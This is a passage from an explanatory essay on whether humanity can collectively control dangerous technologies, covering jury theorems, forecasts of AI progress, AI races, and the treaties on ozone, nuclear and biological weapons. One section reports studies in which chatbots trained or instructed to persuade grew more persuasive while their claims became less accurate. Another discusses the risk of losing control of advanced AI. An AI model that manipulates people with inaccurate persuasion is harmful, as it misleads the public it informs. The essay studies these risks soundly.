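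| Group size | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% on average, with shared misleading evidence on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| 8 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 80% |

Accuracy in the last column can't rise above 80 per cent, however many people vote, because a bigger group is only more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading questions. Sharing evidence makes a group of eleven only slightly less accurate, but adding 90 more people then raises accuracy by only 7 percentage points, compared with 23 when everyone judges independently.

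The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a more realistic jury theorem along these lines. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit equal to the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible and defends only the weaker claim that size helps.

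Discussion gives each person more sources, which makes them better informed, but it also makes people's sources more alike. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review experiments in which social influence sometimes improved a group's judgement and sometimes damaged it. They conclude that the outcome is seldom good when most people blindly follow others.

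Eight billion people therefore provide far fewer than eight billion separate checks on an error. In the example, the first hundred or so voters supply almost all the accuracy that voting can provide, so adding more voters would hardly improve humanity's judgment, but sounder or more varied evidence would. Fairness and the question of who gets to set the goal are still good reasons to let everyone vote.

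### Are some groups generally smarter?

Voting uses very little of what people can do together. They can also divide up a problem, correct each other and produce an answer that none of them had at the start. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", which comes from averaging independent judgements, from collective intelligence, which comes from interaction. If groups had a general collective intelligence, people might be able to measure it and raise it.

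Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for such a factor by giving groups the equivalent of an IQ test. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single statistical factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 18 per cent for the next factor, and it predicted how well the groups then played checkers against a computer. A second study of 152 groups gave similar results. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

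The factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because the women in the sample were better at reading emotions.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples, only seven of them from teams with no connection to Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt failed partly or completely, while every attempt by the original group and its collaborators succeeded. The factor had a moderate correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, but about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.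 In the few samples that measured members' IQ, IQ predicted almost nothing about group performance. This is odd, because earlier meta-analyses, covering far more research, had found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance.

A second meta-analysis from the same year was more favourable. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, which was best predicted by how a group collaborated. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, later analysed the same number of studies, people and groups and preferred a more complicated model, in which the general ability arises from collective memory, attention and reasoning. The disagreement may partly be about the kind of task. *High-performing teams* describes a review in which the single factor appeared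 for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but not for tasks that involve planning, conflict and mixed motives, as governing a technology does.

Even if the factor is real, it is weak evidence about humanity. The groups had two to six members, who could all talk to one another. If everyone alive spoke in turn for one second each, a single round would take about 250 years. The members had also accepted a common task before they began, which humanity has not done. Finally, the statistical method works by comparing many groups on many tasks, and there is only one humanity, so nobody could calculate the factor for it.

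The more useful finding for large societies is that how people interact can matter more than how clever they are. This makes it less obvious that raising individual intelligence would improve collective decisions. Yang and Sandberg are more willing to apply such results to global catastrophes. They compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against a gust from any direction. Their hope is reasonable, but evidence from groups of five can't show that humanity could reach the level of collective intelligence needed to handle such catastrophes.

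### How well experts foresaw AI

Forecasting tournaments test judgements closer to those that controlling AI requires, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to predict events including progress in AI. Some were experts in the relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

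Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

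The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. We therefore can't correct their forecasts by assuming that technology always moves faster than people expect.

The tournament also illustrates the jury theorem and its limit. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, because errors in different directions cancelled out. But it did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

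More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

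By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May and included a question about the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

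The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that can outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The record of these forecasts is a reason to suspect that the dates are too late, though short-term tests of skill differ from the automation of whole occupations.

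The 2022 tournament gives almost no guidance on whom to trust about the long-term dangers. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the questions settled so far, and people who forecast well in the short run did not have a distinctive view of the risks by 2100.

### Feeds, chatbots and public opinion

Most people get their views of AI or gene editing from the news, from other people and increasingly from software that selects or writes what they read, rather than from studying forecasts. A feed that ranks posts for millions of users is a common cause of their opinions in the jury theorem's sense, meaning a single influence that many voters share.

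Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 2023 field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to a chronological feed or one ranked by its algorithm for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This may explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effect, since their users had already been exposed to the algorithms for years.

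Users did not change their party allegiance or become measurably more hostile to the other side. The result comes from one version of one feed in one country, and it doesn't show that anyone's opinions became less accurate. It matters for collective judgement because it shows that one company's ranking system can move many people in the same direction at once, and that turning the system off doesn't undo the change.

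Chatbots can go further, because they argue back. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 per cent of the time. Without them, it had no clear advantage over humans.

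Later work suggests that training and instructing models to persuade is a greater danger than giving them personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added little. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it to use particular strategies made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with information, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

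That combination is worrying for any public that has to judge a technical question. It is less worrying if rival systems argue for opposing views, since some of their influence then cancels out. People in these experiments also knew they were supposed to engage with the arguments, whereas in ordinary life they can ignore a chatbot that lectures them. The effects could still be large if most people asked the same few systems and got the same slanted answer.

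### Many people, few models

If an AI system is useful enough that people copy its answers, it can cause a shared error without deliberately persuading anyone. Researchers on jury theorems have long studied an "opinion leader" whose judgement each voter adopts with some probability, and a popular model can have the same influence on an entire population.

If people judge independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of a very large group is almost always right. Suppose half of the group instead copies an AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time. The average person's accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, but the majority's falls from almost 100 per cent to 90. This is because whenever the system is wrong, everyone who copied it is wrong too, and only 60 per cent of the others are right, which is 30 per cent of the whole group. In this example, the majority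 repeats all the system's mistakes once more than one person in six copies it.

The example favours the crowd by assuming that its members judge independently before they use the system. If shared evidence already limits the majority's accuracy to 80 per cent, as in the table, following the system raises it to 90 per cent. So relying on AI doesn't necessarily make collective judgement worse. The effect depends on whether the system's errors are rarer than the ones people already share, and on whether enough people still check its answers independently to notice when it is wrong.

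Using models from several companies should help, but less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Competition among AI companies may therefore give people better answers without giving them many independent ones.

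People disagree about whether AI will make them better or worse at thinking for themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring 2026 survey, 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37 per cent agreed, and slightly more than that expected people to get worse.

### Failures of knowledge and failures of decision

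Most of the problems so far are failures of knowledge, which affect the sensing stage of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe. They include misleading evidence, slanted feeds, the common errors of AI models, and the past tendency of both specialists and the public to underestimate AI. People also cannot tell whose long-term warnings to believe. This problem may last, because the only conclusive way to test a forecast of catastrophe is to wait and see.

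Humanity can act well on a danger that hardly anyone has noticed, provided the few who have noticed can get through to those with the power to respond. Yang and Sandberg cite Clair Patterson, who built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and the small group of atmospheric scientists who discovered the depletion of the ozone layer. Most people could not have judged either question for themselves, so they needed a reliable way for specialists' findings to reach scientific societies and then governments. These cases weaken the claim that poor judgement among billions of people must prevent control, though they are less reassuring about AI, where the specialists themselves have been too slow.

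Ignorance is also a poor excuse for some kinds of inaction. In 2022 experts gave rapid progress in AI a probability of about one in four. That was too low, but it was easily high enough to justify preparing, just as people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. The warning was even clearer in the spring 2026 survey, where experts gave, on average, a 24 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of human beings. If governments have these figures and still do nothing to prepare, the failure will lie in how they make decisions, and better forecasts alone won't fix it.

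## Whether competition takes the choice away

A government can take the forecasts about AI seriously and still do nothing, because it expects its rivals to take advantage of any restraint. If every government reasons this way, competition will determine how technologies develop, even if most people would prefer a different outcome. This claim is part of Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument and is a version of an old idea about technology and history.

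### Technological determinism

The strong form of technological determinism holds that technology advances by a logic of its own that nobody can change, and that each advance fixes how society will be organised. The weak form holds that technology pushes societies in certain directions, but how far they go depends on their customs, laws and choices. The strong form has a poor record. Karl Marx expected railways to dissolve the caste system in India, but India now has one of the largest rail networks in the world and still has castes. The weak form is easier to believe, but it doesn't help the pessimist much because it allows that people can resist technology's influence.

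The pessimist has to explain why societies can't resist a technology for long. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Some technologies make the societies that use them richer or better at fighting. A society that declines such a technology loses ground to those that adopt it, until it adopts the technology too or its rivals become strong enough to force it to. Over time, competition limits societies to a narrow range of paths, even if nobody wanted to take them.

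Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, but at different scales. A historian of one factory will find managers and workers arguing over which machines to buy, and the argument could have gone either way. Someone who compares continents over centuries will find that nearly all rich societies ended up with factories. Although this makes collective control seem hardest at the largest scale, the pressure to adopt a technology comes from competition with rivals, and humanity as a whole has none. Its parts compete with each other, and an agreement that covered all of them would remove the pressure.

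The pressure also depends on how soon a technology brings benefits. An AI system that writes software can help a country within months, while children born from edited embryos would take about twenty years to start work. A country that banned such edits would have a long time to find out whether it was falling behind.

### Two states and one technology

In a simple model, two states can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building is better whatever the other state does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both build and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the term to AI.

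Restraint can survive if the expected penalty for cheating is large enough. Suppose inspectors catch a builder with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *F*. Against a restrained rival, building yields 4 − *pF*, so restraint is at least as good if *pF* ≥ 1. The threshold is the same if the rival builds, because building gains 1 in that case too. Inspectors who catch half of all cheats need a penalty of 2, but those who catch only one in ten need a penalty of 10, which is far more than building could ever be worth. The states do not have to trust each other for this to work, but someone must be able to punish a great power.

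Without an enforcer, the states may still be able to punish each other. Suppose they play every year, and each holds back until the other builds, then builds for ever. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, so restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

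Most governments could meet that standard, but it gets harder to meet if cheating takes time to discover. A state that can build in secret for *k* years collects 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. If the secret lasts five years, δ has to be at least 0.80. Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed, because two states that each expect the other to build will keep building however patient they are.

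Mutual punishment stops working if one year's lead is decisive, because the rival can't retaliate. The lone builder then gets 4 every year and its rival gets 0. Cheating is worth 4/(1 − δ) and restraint 3/(1 − δ), so cheating is better at every value of δ. The more a state values the future, the more it gains by cheating. An outside penalty could still work in principle, but it would have to outweigh a gain of 1 every year for ever. With δ at 0.9, the expected penalty would have to be at least 10 instead of 1, and it would have to be imposed before the builder was strong enough to refuse it.

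### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a lead the dominance doctrine. The doctrine holds that AI will at some point do most of the work of improving AI, and that whoever reaches that point first will pull further ahead every month, use the lead to develop new weapons, and eventually be able to disarm everyone else with little loss to themselves.

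The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that this misreads how technology spreads, because AI knowledge leaks through publications, departing staff, espionage and the products themselves. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that self-improving AI is the best case for a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it.

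Their examples show that leads in AI have been short so far. This is consistent with the dominance doctrine, which holds that progress will speed up. If AI packed ten years of research into one, a four-month lag would amount to more than three years of work at the old speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this acceleration may already be visible in the work that coding agents do at AI companies. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent. Nobody can yet settle whether a lead would be decisive, but the fear that a rival's lead would be is enough for a government to start racing.

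### Racing by cutting corners

Competition can also make a technology more dangerous while people are still building it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

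Suppose no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams take every precaution if µ/(*en*) is 1 or more. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

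| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, enmity and extra rivals make the race more dangerous. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For example, if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows its own capability and 67 per cent when everyone knows everything.

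This result can be reconciled with the game between two states, in which inspection made restraint possible, because the rivals learn different things in each. Inspectors help to enforce an agreement by reporting whether a state is building the technology, as in nuclear arms control. A team that is already racing uses news of how close a rival is to success to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In practice, an inspector who visits a data centre will learn something about both, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can destroy the trust that agreements need. The percentages assume a race with one winner in which nobody can agree to slow down, so they are not forecasts.

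Rendall and colleagues describe a further problem, which would exist even if every team tried to be careful. Teams will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. For example, if ten teams each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. Large numbers help in Condorcet's jury theorem because the group is wrong only if a majority is, whereas here one team's mistake is enough for a dangerous system to go ahead.

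### Selection against what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks what kinds of mind competition would favour. He imagines that people can "upload", or run their minds as software and copy them. An upload that outsources arithmetic, language and even personal decisions to specialised modules gets more done than one that does its own thinking. The outsourcers gradually replace the others, and the result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the minds remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

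Bostrom argues that evolution could take away these pleasures even though it gave them to people, because human desires already fail to match what evolution rewards. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and hardly any men do. People reproduce too slowly for selection to correct this mismatch quickly, but it could act much faster on uploads, whose population could double in days. Bostrom also doubts that jokes and dancing would survive as ways of showing off one's abilities, like a peacock's tail, because an auditor could certify those abilities more efficiently.

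Minds that enjoy life could lose the competition without dying out. Suppose they begin with half the world's wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while their harder-working competitors manage 3 per cent. After a century their share is about 27 per cent, and after five centuries it is less than 1 per cent. Bostrom would call this a disaster because the resources they lost out on could have supported better lives. That judgement is debatable, since the losers would by then be thousands of times richer than when they started. Their safety is a more serious concern, because it would depend on far more powerful neighbours respecting their property rights.

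Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. Nobody knows whether minds without consciousness or leisure would be more productive, and societies can use taxes and laws to change which kinds of mind prosper. But a country that taxed its most efficient minds would fall behind one that didn't, so he concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going. Like Dafoe's, his argument assumes that any loss of efficiency sets a competitor back quickly and severely enough to matter.

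### What competition leaves open

Constructivists, who hold that society shapes technology, question whether efficiency has a fixed meaning. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* summarises the simplest objection: people develop new drugs because they want treatments, so the demand comes before the technology. Historians of technology often cite the bicycle. In the 1880s, athletic young men thought the high-wheeled bicycle was a fine machine, but nearly everybody else thought it was dangerous. Engineers could not say which design worked best until people had decided what a bicycle was for.

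The bicycle case also partly supports the determinist. Many cyclists laughed at air-filled tyres until riders who used them began to win races. Competition decided the matter, but only after people had chosen to compete on speed. The constructivist reply is therefore more convincing about the details of a design than about whether anything like the bicycle would have appeared. Those details can matter a great deal for control, because AI built as many specialised tools may be easier to govern than AI that acts on its own across every field.

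Believing that a technology is unavoidable can also discourage people from trying to shape it. Dotson (2015) studies how such beliefs arise, including through the slogan "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors shouldn't need approval in advance.

### Whether there is an AI race

The rivalry people most often have in mind is between the United States and China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that much of the story of a race is fiction. Writing in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke conclude that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence and mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, notes that China's main AI plan never mentions general intelligence or superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's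 computing power to build either. American companies have used the idea of a race to seek contracts and oppose regulation. The article recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", which one official later decided was a sales pitch.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they do want to build general intelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also found a shift in rhetoric but no race. They and Rendall later wrote, more cautiously, that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". That paper relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so it adds less support than an independent investigation would.

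He also argues that the story could be self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already treated talk of a race as a risk in itself. In the two-state game, such talk should make no difference, since building is the better choice whatever a state believes about its rival. But the game's payoffs leave out the possibility that the technology harms its builder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

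Suppose instead that any attempt to build has an even chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both states with 0. A lone builder now expects 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. If both build, each expects 0.5, more than the 0 it would get by holding back alone. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, and holding back has the higher expected payoff if the other state is more than one third likely to hold back too. An advertising campaign that lowered a government's estimate of that probability from one half to one quarter would give it reason to build. Its rival, seeing this, would then have good reason to build too.

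This way out of the prisoner's dilemma works only if the risk of catastrophe is above one in four, the point at which building alone becomes worse than mutual restraint, and governments believe that it is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

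Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think that the race to general intelligence is between American companies. If they are right, the competitors all answer to a single government, which could impose the penalties that are hard to impose on a great power. The companies have argued against such penalties because China would pull ahead, so the belief in a foreign race makes the domestic one harder to control.

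## What the control of earlier dangerous technologies shows

Governments have tried before to restrain technologies that gave someone an advantage. Three of the best-known attempts were meant to cover the whole world, with very different results. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals has nearly reached its goal, and limits on nuclear weapons have partly reached theirs. The Soviet Union, one of the sponsors of the ban on biological weapons, secretly ran a huge programme to develop them during the years when the ban looked like a success.

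### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The first global agreement, in 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 set a goal for industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened the goal twice in five years, first to a complete phase-out by 2000 and then to one by 1996, with more time for developing countries.

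British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had established what caused the hole. Collingridge thought that certainty about a technology's harms would come too late to control it. Governments acted without that certainty, though thirteen years after Molina and Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone.

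The weather changes the size of the ozone hole from year to year, so tracking its recovery takes long records. Comparing only 2025 and 2026 could make it look as if the treaty had stopped working. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency. An unusually powerful ring of wind around Antarctica had prolonged the ozone loss. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

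The member governments, which now include every country in the world, make decisions at a yearly meeting. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join was costly. It also pays developing countries to comply. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on a fund of $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money carried over.

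The hardest test of enforcement involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, which suggested new production. Campaigners found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The complete control loop that Chin and colleagues describe therefore worked, even against producers who were trying to hide. But few stations were close enough to identify sources elsewhere, and nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

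Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

A loophole in the protocol may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the ingredients for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical leak at 3.6 per cent and found that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Some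 feedstocks go into the gases that are replacing earlier CFC substitutes, and some into plastics for electric car batteries. Without further measures, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066, though ozone itself should recover sooner there. The campaign group EIA reports that governments have discussed the problem for hours without reaching a decision.

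Even when a treaty has almost succeeded, governments can evidently neglect the monitoring needed to notice such problems. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the means of tracking long-term recovery are disappearing. At their November meeting, governments failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on better tools against illegal trade.

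### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets unequal terms for its members. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire any.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material in civilian plants stays there. This works best at sites that governments declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a bomb largely at sites it had never declared, some of them next to buildings the inspectors used to visit. The agency then gained broader inspection rights, but only in countries that accept them.

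No institution decides for the world as a whole who may have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear states each have a veto. In practice, powerful countries have done much of the enforcing themselves. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to abandon weapons programmes. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite years of threats and sanctions. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, and the United States both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

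The spread has still been much slower than people feared. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Comparing today's total with Kennedy's figures somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because he was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, and some of the countries then listed as possible nuclear powers might never have wanted a bomb. Even so, dozens of countries without nuclear weapons could probably build them today.

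Limits on existing arsenals are in worse shape. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025, but most of that fall came in the decade or so after the Cold War, and China is now adding warheads quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia had offered to respect the limits informally for another year if the United States did too, but such a promise would not restore inspections.

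### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Three years later it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the equipment for the two looks much the same.

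The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its request for an investigation.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989.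 President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. If he is right, the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and also left the Americans unable to prove that they weren't cheating.

Negotiators spent years on a plan to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention through declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to find ways to strengthen it, including through verification, but the group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.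 The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive biological weapons programmes, which both deny.

Hardly anyone has used biological weapons in war since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. This may be less because of the convention than because the weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them.

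### What made the difference

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies at first | A few states, with scarce materials | Any state with a drug industry, perhaps small groups |
| Substitutes | Good ones within years | Alliances with a nuclear power | Other weapons |
| Visibility | Gases that instruments detect far away | Large plants and test explosions | Very low |
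| Military value | Almost none | Very high | Doubtful |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow after the 1950s | Slow at first, now fast |

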